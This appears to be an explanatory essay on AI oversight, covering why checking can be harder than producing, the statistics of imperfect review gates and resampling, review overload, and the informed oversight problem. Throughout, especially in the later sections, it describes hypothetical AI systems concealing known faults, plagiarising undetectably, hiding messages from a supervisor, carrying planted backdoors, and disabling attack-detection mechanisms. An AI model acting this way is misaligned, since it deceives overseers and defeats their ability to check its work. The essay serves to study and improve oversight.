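Wentworth gives a case in which checking is harder than producing. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since a single line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. A supervisor can run a program and may see it stop, but if it is still running after a year, she doesn't know whether it ever will.

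People discussing the post often disagreed because they had different tasks in mind. Whether checking is easier than producing depends largely on who picks the problem. With the exams, the university sets the problem and the system has to solve it. With the halting program, the system can choose an easy program to write, while a general checker has to handle any program. One commenter gives the example of a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to check that it qualifies.

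The supervisor can respond by accepting only clear cases. Another commenter compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile seems to be 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler. Likewise, a supervisor can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. Many websites similarly let users write only in a simple format, because it is hard to verify that arbitrary web code is harmless.

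Wentworth replies that this may not work against an adversary, who would look for a program that obviously seems to halt but doesn't. He accepts that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, but only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. He thinks almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried a death sentence. The commenter answers that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. That seems right when mistakes are tolerable, but that chance may be far too low for an unacceptable output, such as a patch that exposes people's mail.

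The two also disagree about how well tricks can be hidden. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for programs that appear innocent but do something malicious, and found that a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone had pointed it out. He asked for an example of a security hole that is very hard to confirm. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little. The commenter suggested looking at cases that can be tested in practice. An expert who cannot explain a hole to him can still demonstrate it by breaking into the system.

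This is a good argument about confirming faults, but the supervisor also has to decide when to stop looking for them. A third participant objects that the supervisor can fix every fault an AI points out and still have no reason to believe its report that none are left.

The dispute is also partly about whether the system has to supply a proof. In Wentworth's example, it hands over a program without giving any reason to believe that the program halts. If the supervisor demands a reason, the system could point out that the program contains no loops and never calls itself, which she can check. She can also reject any proof that is too hard for her to follow. But demanding a proof doesn't help with every claim. For example, even if a plan contains no hidden message, she can't easily confirm that from the plan alone, and the system may have no short proof to offer.

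Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, makes a more technical objection. She argues that P ≠ NP is a conjecture about questions, whereas Wentworth's example concerns one particular way of proving the answers. If the verifier may choose any valid kind of proof, checking never has to be harder than finding. Given an algorithm that finds a proof whenever one exists, the verifier can run it herself instead of reading a written proof. Kosoy adds that the interesting claim is that, for some questions, checking is feasible with the right kind of proof but finding a proof of any kind is not.

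Her reasoning is correct, but it does little to help a weaker supervisor. A verifier who runs the algorithm is redoing the work. The supervisor isn't capable enough to do that alone, and if she asks the system to do it for her, she has to trust its answer.

Finally, all these results, like interactive proofs of proximity, need an exactly stated question. "Does this program halt?" is exact, even though no general method answers it. More computing power would not make a request for a good patch exact. The same lack of exactness matters to people who hope to delegate alignment research to AI systems.

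### A refrigerator, a contractor's code and an essay

Alignment researchers have used choosing a refrigerator as an example of a goal that nobody can write down. Suppose the supervisor asks a system which of 300 refrigerators she should buy. She can check that its choice fits the gap in her kitchen and costs less than her limit. If the system claims that none of the others is cheaper to run, a computer can check that against the list. But she wants the refrigerator that will suit her best over many years, and she can't turn that into a test. A formal proof would have to start from assumptions about what she values, and she might not notice if they were wrong. She doesn't need the best refrigerator, though. She mainly has to avoid one that won't fit or might catch fire, and she can state those conditions quite well.

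Code from a contractor, whether a person or an AI, is a harder case because its faults can be serious and hard to see. The supervisor wants code that does what she asked and has no security holes. When she writes code herself, she can keep to techniques she understands, but the contractor may use ones she doesn't. She can refuse code she finds confusing and ask for a simpler version. This protects her when she is unsure, but not when the code seems clear and she has overlooked something.

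She could also require a formal proof that the code meets a specification. For a function that sorts a list, the specification is short. The output must contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. For a mail program, writing down everything she wants could take as much work as writing the code. She would have to say who counts as a stranger and whether a message preview on a locked phone counts as reading someone's mail. If she forgets the preview, a valid proof may still leave the mail exposed. She might do better to ask for a proof of a few narrow properties and test the rest.

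Some parts of an essay are easier to check than others. Suppose a city councillor asks for 2,000 words on whether the city should build a tram line. She can check the length at a glance and trace each figure to its source in a few minutes. She can probably also tell whether the essay is clear, even if she couldn't have written it so well. But she can't judge whether it is fair without knowing what it left out. A similar city may have achieved the same results with bus lanes at a third of the cost, and careful footnotes to everything else would not reveal that. Osano draws the same distinction in mathematics, between verification that takes little effort and is limited in scope and verification that requires nearly the competence needed to do the work. The councillor could make her task easier by asking instead for a table of what comparable cities built and paid, with a source for each entry,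 but then she would have to work out the argument herself.

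## Catching unacceptable outputs with an imperfect check

Few outputs come with a test as reliable as Freivalds' or a proof that Lean can check. Usually the supervisor relies on a review, some tests or an AI judge, each of which accepts some bad outputs and rejects some good ones.

An imperfect check is better at ruling out unacceptable outputs than at picking the best one. To rank five patches for the duplicate-message bug, the supervisor has to notice small differences, such as which patch will be easiest to maintain in three years. But most patches are far from the line between usable and dangerous, and she can refuse the doubtful ones, just as she could send back a program that didn't obviously halt. She may lose a good patch by refusing it, but refusing it doesn't expose anyone's mail.

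Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people won't accept it happening even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Reinforcement learning normally aims for the highest total reward, so enough good driving could make up for the accident. Christiano instead considers the probability of a catastrophe separately from the reward the system earns if none occurs.

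His model includes a judge who labels records of what the system saw and did. A record counts as catastrophic only if the system made a terrible decision in a situation it should have been able to handle. A commenter explains that the judge can't go by outcomes alone because, if anything can happen, some disaster may follow whatever the system does, and then no system could pass. Similarly, a patch is unacceptable if it lets strangers in, but it doesn't become unacceptable because a flood destroys the mail server the next day.

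Christiano thinks a person can be the judge while AI systems are weak. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so he wants the judge to be a team of people and AI that together are more competent than the system. Having to catch only unacceptable outputs makes the supervisor's task easier, but she still has to recognise them.

### The arithmetic of a gate

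Suppose a gate accepts 95% of good patches and 10% of bad (unacceptable) ones. If 900 of 1,000 patches are good, the gate accepts 855 good patches and 10 bad ones, so about 1.2% of the accepted patches are bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 are good, the same gate accepts 95 good patches and 90 bad ones, so about 49% of those accepted are bad.

| Good patches among all patches | Accepted by the gate | Bad patches among those accepted |
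|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 87% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 53% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 19% | 49% |
| 1% | 11% | 91% |

Let g be the share of outputs that are good, τ the share of good outputs that the gate accepts, and f the share of bad outputs that it accepts. The share of bad outputs among those accepted is

f(1 − g) / (τg + f(1 − g)).

For a given g, this share depends only on the ratio of τ to f. A stricter gate that accepts 50% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones has a much higher ratio, so it would reduce the 49% to about 15% and the 1.2% to about 0.2%. But it would also reject half of the good patches.

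In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured this kind of loss on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. An AI agent that submitted one patch per bug fixed 32.5% of them. When an AI judge had to approve each patch first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. This measure treats a harmful patch and a missing patch as equally bad, so it doesn't capture the benefit of blocking harmful patches, which is the main reason to require approval.

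### Drawing again until something passes

When the gate rejects a patch, the supervisor can keep asking the system for another until one passes. Retrying makes her more likely to get a patch, but that patch is no safer than one accepted on the first try. Suppose each attempt at a certain bug has a 10% chance of being good. With the first gate above, each attempt has a 9.5% chance of being good and accepted and a 9% chance of being bad and accepted. The odds that the accepted patch is good are therefore 9.5 to 9, however many attempts were rejected before it.

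Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a good output after at most N attempts as

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the chance that an attempt is good and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. In the example, this chance rises from 9.5% with one attempt to 50% with twenty, and can never exceed about 51%. The chance of ending up with a bad patch rises as well, from 9% to 48%. With a single attempt, the supervisor would most likely have received nothing.

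Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in short programming exercises. They had models of the time, such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, write many solutions to each exercise. They accepted the solutions that passed the exercise's original tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to check which of those were right. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their accepted solutions were wrong.

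The team then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the check. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if attempts cost nothing. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to try at all.

More attempts made the results worse because some exercises were harder than others. Suppose that 90% of the system's patches are good for half of all bugs, but only 1% are good for the other half. With the same gate, a patch that passes on the first attempt is bad 11% of the time. A patch that passes on the fifth attempt, after four rejections, is bad 91% of the time, because by then almost every easy bug has an accepted patch. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirms the pattern in mathematics, where human experts who rechecked accepted answers found more wrong ones among those that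 had taken more attempts. The supervisor should therefore know how many patches the gate rejected before accepting the one she is reviewing.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested the ceiling with AI judges instead of fixed tests. They subtracted a model's accuracy from the accuracy of the answers a judge accepted, and found that this difference predicted quite well how much resampling would help. In the example above, the difference is about 41 percentage points if 10% of outputs are good and about 9 points if 90% are. In the first case, only about 51% of accepted outputs are good, so a gate can greatly improve weak work and still leave it far too unreliable to use.

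Later work also suggests that f can vary between systems. Iyengar used published solutions by 17 models to calculate how often a wrong solution passed the original tests. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but the tests missed a larger share of them. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' accepted solutions was wrong. The two findings are compatible because the weaker models produced many more wrong solutions.

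Both studies use models that are now well out of date, so their percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But a company that measured f for its gate on one system shouldn't assume that the same f applies to the next, especially if developers trained the new system to pass the check. For judges that give numerical scores, Iyengar found that resetting the threshold for each model removed the difference between a weaker and a stronger model, but a pass/fail test has no threshold to reset.

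### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether 1.2% is an acceptable share depends on how much harm a bad output does. At low stakes, individual errors do little damage and someone can correct them later, so the average result is what matters. If each bad patch only makes the mail program slower, the supervisor can compare that harm with the value of a good patch. If 90% of the AI's patches are good, using the accepted ones is worthwhile as long as a bad patch does less than about 85 times as much harm as a good one does good. If only 10% are good, a bad patch can do at most about as much harm as a good one does good.

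When the stakes are high, even one false acceptance is too many. Suppose one patch in 10,000 would let strangers read everyone's mail, and the system writes 100,000 patches over several years. About ten would be this dangerous. If the gate has a 10% chance of letting each one through, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. To bring this below 1%, the gate would have to miss no more than about one dangerous patch in a thousand.

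It would also be hard to show that a gate is this good. To be 95% confident, the supervisor would have to plant about 3,000 dangerous faults and see the gate catch every one. The planted faults would have to resemble the faults the system produces, and she may not know what those are.

Christiano proposes looking for catastrophic behaviour before an AI goes into use. A second AI, the adversary, invents situations in which the first might do something catastrophic, and each success becomes a training example. He sees serious problems with this and doesn't think it can work alone. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a reader's notes on his work, describes another option, a fast catastrophe detector that is allowed a few false alarms. Allowing false alarms lets designers set the detector to react to weaker signs of danger.

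A supervisor can also set different thresholds for different patches. A change to the wording of a help page might need only a glance, whereas a change to the permission code could need tests and two reviews. This works only if she can tell what a patch might damage.

### Faults that several reviewers miss

Adding reviewers catches more dangerous faults only if the reviewers don't all miss the same ones. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of dangerous faults. If three reviewers miss faults independently, all three will miss a given fault only 0.1% of the time. But if each reviewer misses exactly those faults that involve an undocumented service, the three together still miss 10%.

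AI judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, each assessed by eight AI judges. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. A single judge picked at random accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine such picks accepted 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Compared with a single randomly picked judge, a majority vote is more likely to accept a wrong answer that most judges accept and less likely to accept one that most reject.

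A judge is more likely to miss the same errors as the system it checks if the two are similar. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models and found that judging was most useful when the judge and the model that wrote the answer came from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. A company whose coding agent reviews its own patches would therefore probably benefit from using another developer's model as the reviewer.

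Human errors can repeat too. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, participants searched the same displays twice. In some kinds of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. In other displays, double misses were about as common as expected by chance. A supervisor can catch more faults by using checks that fail for different reasons. Running the patch may reveal a fault that every reader missed, as long as the fault shows up during the test.

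### Accepting only what one understands

The supervisor might try to avoid false acceptances by rejecting any output she doesn't understand. A reader suggested this rule to Christiano in an online discussion. The rule would limit the system to what its supervisor can follow, but the reader thought this acceptable because the supervisor could become more capable later.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Suppose the system changes a waiting time in the mail program from 30 to 47 seconds, and a rare crash stops. Nobody can say why 47 seconds works. Under the rule, the supervisor refuses the patch and the crashes continue. By the time she has enough help to understand it, the system may be offering better patches that she can't understand either.

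The crashes may seem to have stopped only because the longer wait prevents the program from reporting them, so she could be wrong to accept the patch on that basis. Christiano objects that anyone who accepts a good result as sufficient is again vulnerable to whatever the system knows about that result that they don't.

The reader also proposed that the system explain its reasons. Explanations would help the supervisor recognise good patches, but Christiano pointed out that she sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and a system trying to get its patch accepted has little incentive to give one.

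It is also unclear what the rule requires. Every patch has some effects the supervisor understands and others she doesn't, and she can't rule out effects she has never thought of. For example, she may fully understand a line that changes how the program writes the time in its log. If she doesn't know that another program reads the log to decide who is still logged in, she will accept the patch and believe she has followed the rule.

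The reader asked whether her own decisions carry the same risk. Christiano thought they mostly don't, because people who make a sophisticated decision usually know why it works. Only bad luck or a very powerful search would lead them to a harmful action that looks good. An AI system may be such a search. Another participant imagined a system that looks for harmful plans with ordinary-sounding explanations. Refusing confusing plans would not stop it, because its plans wouldn't be confusing.

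The rule is more practical if it applies only to the harm the supervisor wants to prevent. If she can confirm that the waiting time belongs to a part of the program with no access to messages or permissions, she can accept the patch without knowing why 47 seconds works. The worst result would be more crashes, and she could then change the number back.

### Rare faults

The calculations so far assume that the gate lets through the same share of bad outputs however rare they are. This is probably too optimistic for human reviewers. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people search much less accurately when the target seldom appears, as with knives in luggage or tumours in X-rays.

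Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most a tenth of the images, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Experts also do worse when targets are rare. In a study described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of cancers during normal screening, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a smartphone game about airport security spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

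If code reviewers behave similarly, they will become less reliable as the systems they check improve. Suppose only 1% of patches are bad. If reviewers miss 40% of the bad patches instead of 10%, about 0.4% of accepted patches will be bad instead of 0.1%. That is still lower than the 1.2% for the system whose patches are 90% good, but the improvement is smaller than the table suggests. None of these experiments measured code review, and following the logic of a program differs from looking for a shape in a picture.

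Researchers disagree about how easy the problem is to fix. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people mostly respond too quickly when targets are rare, and that they catch many of their mistakes if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to lapses of attention. In an earlier series of seven experiments by Wolfe and others, neither having two people search together nor forcing people to answer more slowly helped. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. A software company could try the same by planting faulty patches in the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which they missed. It would also learn roughly how many faults its gate lets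 through.

### More patches than people can review

Reviewers also miss faults in patches they hardly look at. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes to the company's code between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, AI tools were writing about 90% of new changes. There were 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

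| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such figures miss many defects and incidents. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

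The evidence from open-source software is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

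AI reviewers can handle the extra volume, but they may share blind spots with the system that wrote the code. Newman and colleagues also found no sign that developers who used AI for review had less trouble keeping up, although those who were already struggling may have been more likely to adopt it.

According to the model in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), thorough review is possible only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' available time. If that workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the available time delays the shortfall by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured its limits in a real organisation. Naito proposes capping the amount of work that enters review. A software company, for example, would leave some AI-written patches unused until a person has time to read them.

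## Faults that only the system knows about

Giving the supervisor more time to read a patch doesn't help much if the fault depends on something the system noticed while writing it. Suppose the system stops the duplicate messages by keeping recent mail in a cache, a temporary store that several parts of the program share. While testing the idea, it finds that two customers with the same display name would share an entry and see each other's mail. Display names don't appear anywhere in the patch's 300 lines. The supervisor could confirm the fault in a minute by opening two accounts with the same display name, but she would have to think of that test among thousands of others.

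Here, a system "knows" something if that information affects its choice of output, or if someone could recover it from the computation that produced the output. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious or wants to deceive anyone.

Christiano worked on this difficulty in early 2016, when he named the informed oversight problem. He asked when a system that tries to earn a high score from its supervisor will also produce what is really most valuable. He first explained why this should happen, and then why it often doesn't.

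### When pleasing the supervisor is enough

Suppose the supervisor's score is her honest best estimate of the output's true value, given everything she knows:

B(x, y) = E[U(x, y) | S].

S stands for her knowledge, and E for the expected value, the average over all the possibilities her knowledge leaves open, weighted by how likely they are. A stands for what the system knows, and we assume for now that she knows all of it and more.

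The system can't be sure what score she will give, because she knows things it doesn't. It can only choose the output with the highest expected score given A. A basic rule of probability, the law of iterated expectations, shows what that choice amounts to:

E[ E[U | S] | A ] = E[U | A].

The left side is the score the system expects from the supervisor, and the right side is the system's own estimate of the output's true value. Since the two are equal for every output, the output the system expects to score highest is also the one it expects to be worth most. Suppose the system estimates that a patch has a 70% chance of working, and the supervisor will be able to tell whether it does. The supervisor gives a working patch a score of 1 and any other patch 0. The system's expected score is then 0.7, which is also its estimate of the patch's value.

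The supervisor doesn't have to score every patch correctly, as long as the system can't predict whether her score will be too high or too low. jessicat calls such a score an efficient estimate relative to the system. The supervisor and the system must also start with the same prior probabilities.

The argument fails once the system notices facts about its chosen output while producing it. A then contains something that S doesn't, and the two sides of the equation can differ. The supervisor may know far more about mail programs than the system does, but she has not had the thoughts that led to this patch.

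Suppose the supervisor can choose between the cached version and a plain repair worth 0.7. A sound cache is worth 0.9 and a faulty one is worth nothing. In her experience 2% of such caches are faulty, so she scores the cached version at about 0.88. If the system hasn't found a fault, its estimate is the same as hers, and submitting the cached version is right on average, even though it will sometimes turn out badly. If the system has found a fault, the cached version is worth nothing, but she still scores it at 0.88, so a system that aims for the highest score will submit it. The 2% figure was reasonable for caches in general, but not for one that the system submits after finding a fault in it.

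Christiano assumed that the supervisor was more capable than the system, and found that even this would not be enough. Such a supervisor lacks only what the system noticed while working on this output. A weaker one may also not know how caches usually fail, in which case the system can predict many of her errors without discovering anything unusual.

### Plagiarism, Sudoku and one-way functions

In Christiano's main example, the supervisor wants an original critical analysis of some topic, and the system may use a large library. She can look at only a small part of the library, so if the system copies its analysis from an obscure book, she may not find out, even if she is the better critic.

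A system doesn't have to be clever to hide a fault from its supervisor. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical program that writes novels and is less intelligent than a person by many measures. It could copy a novel and disguise it with a simple rewriting scheme. A text search might then find nothing, although anyone who compared the two books would see the resemblance.

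In the plagiarism case, the system has read a book that the supervisor hasn't, but the same problem can arise when both have seen the same material. jessicat gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many possible solutions, where the task is to fill in some of the empty squares so that they form part of a complete solution. The system solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of its answer. The supervisor can solve the puzzle too, but her solution will probably differ from the system's squares, so she can't tell whether they are right by comparing the two. To check them, she would have to find a solution that includes those squares. A computer can do this almost instantly for a newspaper puzzle, so the example applies to much larger grids, where the search could take far too long.

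The difficulty is starker with a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard one, turns a text of any length into a string of 256 bits. Let O be such a function, and suppose a string y is valuable if it equals O(111x) for some string x. The system can easily produce a valuable string by choosing an x, putting 111 in front of it and applying O. The supervisor sees only y, which looks like any other string of 256 bits, so she has no basis for scoring it.

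jessicat then reverses the goal, so that y is valuable only if it is not O(111x) for any short x. The system is supposed to draw y at random, which will almost certainly give a good string. But it could also choose a short x and calculate y from it. The supervisor can't tell which it did.

Christiano also used a model in which both parties can consult an oracle, a black box that returns a random-looking answer to each question. The supervisor sets a task x and has a natural test for whether an output is good. The system can pick a string z and return O(zxx), the oracle's answer to z followed by two copies of x. This output passes the test but is worthless, and the supervisor can show that it is worthless only if she finds z. If z is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ possibilities. Even if she has far more computing power than the system, and can consult the oracle a billion times when the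 system consulted it only a thousand times, her chance of finding z is about one in 10²¹.

### Proofs that an output is good, and proofs that it is bad

A commenter on jessicat's entry points out that in some of these examples the system could give a short proof that its output is good, while in others a short proof could only show that the output is bad.

| Output | What the system could reveal | What this would prove |
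|---|---|---|
| Partial Sudoku solution | the completed grid | the output is good |
| String that should equal O(111x) | x | the output is good |
| String that should not equal O(111x) | x, if it used one | the output is bad |
| Original analysis | the book it copied, if any | the output is bad |
| Answer in the oracle model | z, if it used one | the output is bad |
| Patch with a shared cache | the two accounts with the same name | the output is bad |

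If a short proof of quality exists, the supervisor can require it, as she could with the program that halts. A system optimizing for a high score then has a strong incentive to provide the proof, such as the completed grid.

This doesn't work for the other examples. A system that copied its analysis could prove it by naming the book, but it would then lose the score. A system that wrote its own analysis has no comparable proof, because no short document can prove that a text resembles none of the books in a library. A supervisor who rejects everything that comes without a proof of quality will therefore reject all the good analyses too.

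Hidden messages belong in the second group. A picture or a text may carry a message meant for someone else, and a well-hidden one can be impossible for the supervisor to distinguish from chance, however intelligent she is. She then has to score outputs with and without a message the same, so her scores don't discourage hidden messages. jessicat mentions that the supervisor might require the system to draw the random string in a provably random way. That would solve the problem for the random string, but not for outputs that shouldn't be random, such as a patch.

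Real outputs usually fall between the two groups, with arguments on both sides. The commenter suggests asking how to elicit the negative arguments. One later answer is to have a second model critique the output.

Two results in cryptography describe cases where a weaker inspector will not find evidence of a problem by herself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a flaw in it that no inspector with realistic computing power can find by testing the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under similar assumptions, there are some models for which no filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both results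 prove that such cases can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

### Rewarding approval and information

Christiano suggested having the system produce a report along with its output, to help the supervisor judge it. For an analysis, the report could list the works it drew on or copied from. The system's reward would then be

B + w·I,

where B is the supervisor's score once she has read the report, I measures how much the report told her, and w is the weight she gives to information. The hope is that the system will choose good outputs because of B and disclose what it knows about them because of I.

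This can fail whether w is small or large. In an invented example, the supervisor scores a copied analysis 0.9 if she doesn't know it is copied and 0.1 if she does. She scores an original analysis 0.7, and a report on it would barely change her score.

| What the system does | B | I | Reward if w = 0.2 | Reward if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies and conceals the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
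| copies and names the source | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| writes its own analysis | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

When the weight w is below 0.8, the system does best by copying and keeping quiet. Above 0.8, it does best by copying and confessing, because a confession of plagiarism is much more informative than a report that there is nothing to confess. The original analysis is not the best choice at any weight.

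A middle weight can work with other numbers. If the supervisor gave the original analysis 0.85, any w between 0.5 and about 0.83 would favour it. But to choose such a weight, she would need to know roughly how much the system gains by concealing a fault, which varies from one task to the next.

Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes the same dilemma. If a good explanation lowers the supervisor's opinion of an output, the system will tend to choose outputs that are easy to explain but not necessarily good, or outputs that seem good but which it leaves unexplained. The commenter on jessicat's entry attributes the preference for easily explained outputs to the same system both picking the output and earning the reward for information.

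It is also unclear what a report should contain. A list of sources can reveal plagiarism but not a hidden message. As Taylor and colleagues point out, the system may also do something else wrong that nobody considered when designing the report. A form covering every known kind of fault would have no place for the one involving customers with the same display name. A free-text report could describe any fault, but the supervisor would have to judge how informative it was without knowing what it left out.

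### A supervisor who remembers explanations

Saunders proposes that the supervisor score the output before reading its explanation, rather than after. In scoring, she draws on every explanation she has read before. She rewards an explanation only for telling her something new.

Suppose the system copies an analysis and names the source. With w = 1, the supervisor gives the analysis 0.9, because she hasn't read the explanation yet, and the system receives another 1 for revealing the plagiarism. If it does this again, she recognises the plagiarism and gives the analysis 0.1, and the explanation earns nothing because she already knows what it says. An original analysis, which would earn 0.7 or a little more, is now the better choice. Each output is a separate training episode, so the system gains nothing by doing badly in one to do better later. Under this scheme, explaining a fault never lowers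 the system's reward in the same episode.

The proposal works only if explanations teach the supervisor about more than one output. If the system explains only that its third paragraph comes from page 40 of a certain book, it can copy from another book next time and collect the full reward again. With a million books to copy from, it could do this for a very long time. A more useful explanation would describe the method, for example that the system picks books with few readers and replaces every fifth word. The supervisor could then look for signs of it in later work.

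Saunders lists several weaknesses. Training the system to explain itself becomes harder because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. The system may also learn to exploit a fault before it learns to explain it well enough, and until then the supervisor can't detect that anything is wrong. Finally, some faults may have no explanation that applies beyond a single case.

If the stakes are high, the first occurrence of a fault matters too. In training, the supervisor can reward a copied analysis and then discard it. But if the output is a patch that people will use, she has to read the system's explanation before installing the patch, and reject the patch if the explanation reveals a fault, even though the system has earned its reward. She also has to be sure that the system has explained everything.

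### Small chances of detection and large penalties

Another of Saunders's proposals, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, does not need the system to explain anything. Saunders supposes that the supervisor has a method that detects a forbidden output with a small but known probability p. Whenever she detects one, she imposes a penalty inversely proportional to p. The idea goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe if it is less certain.

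Suppose ordinary scores run from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 1/p. The expected reward for a forbidden output is then at most

(1 − p)·1 − p·(1/p) = −p,

which is below zero. Any permitted output with a score of zero or more is better.

In the plagiarism example, the supervisor could compare each analysis with ten books drawn at random from a library of 10,000. If the system copied from one book in the library, she would have a 0.1% chance of drawing it, so the penalty would be 1,000. She would read only a small part of the library, and the system would still lose on average by copying.

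This reasoning assumes that the system correctly anticipates the penalty. In the oracle model, the supervisor can guess z at random, but if z is 100 bits long, her chance of success is about one in 10³⁰, so the penalty would have to be about 10³⁰. A system that learned only from the rewards it received would almost never receive this penalty, so the penalty would not affect what it learned.

False accusations also become a serious problem. If the supervisor wrongly detects plagiarism in one of every million original analyses, a penalty of 1,000 gives an honest system an average penalty of 0.001 per analysis, which is tolerable. A penalty of 10³⁰ would make every original analysis look disastrous. Saunders considers guessing arbitrary pieces of advice in the hope that one reveals a fault, but warns that some might convince the supervisor that every safe output is forbidden.

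Uncertainty about what counts as copying would also distort the system's choices. Many people have written about Shakespeare, so an analysis of his work is quite likely to resemble an existing book by accident. A system facing large penalties might prefer to write about an obscure blog post, even if an analysis of Shakespeare would be more valuable. In Saunders's first version, it would also tend to prefer outputs whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect. He suggests basing the penalty on the probability that an output is forbidden, but acknowledges that the supervisor can't realistically know the exact chance of detection. A safe underestimate of that chance would still deter outputs the system knows are forbidden.

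To check the patch, the supervisor would need a random test with a known chance of revealing the fault. Opening random pairs of accounts would occasionally produce two with the same name, but she can calculate how often only if she already knows that names are the problem. If she hasn't thought of a fault, she can't design such a test or calculate its chance of revealing the fault.

### Knowing what the system knows

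A more direct repair, based on the original argument, would be to let the supervisor see everything the system thought while it was producing the output. S would then contain A again, and her score would be enough. jessicat mentions this option, but it requires the supervisor to understand how the system represents its thoughts. A log of the files the system opened would not show that it had noticed anything about display names, though a written chain of thought might, if it included the relevant thoughts.

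Taylor and colleagues reviewed methods available in 2016 for making models more transparent. Some methods estimated which parts of an input most influenced a decision, and others used models simple enough for a person to inspect completely. They considered this work a good first step, but found that it had not yet addressed highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors. *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* sketches a small experiment on the same question. The system produces a representation and has a network that extracts information from it. The system gives the supervisor a copy of this network, which she can run to see how far the representation misled her. The system also chooses how honest to be by deciding how much random noise to add to her copy.

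Christiano later made the requirement more explicit, saying that the supervisor needs to be able to work out everything the system knows about how good a proposed output is. He gave the example of a system that defends a computer network. The supervisor may see every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because harmless-looking traffic can cause great damage. If she rewards the system whenever she sees no sign of an attack, it may learn to disable the mechanisms that would have revealed one.

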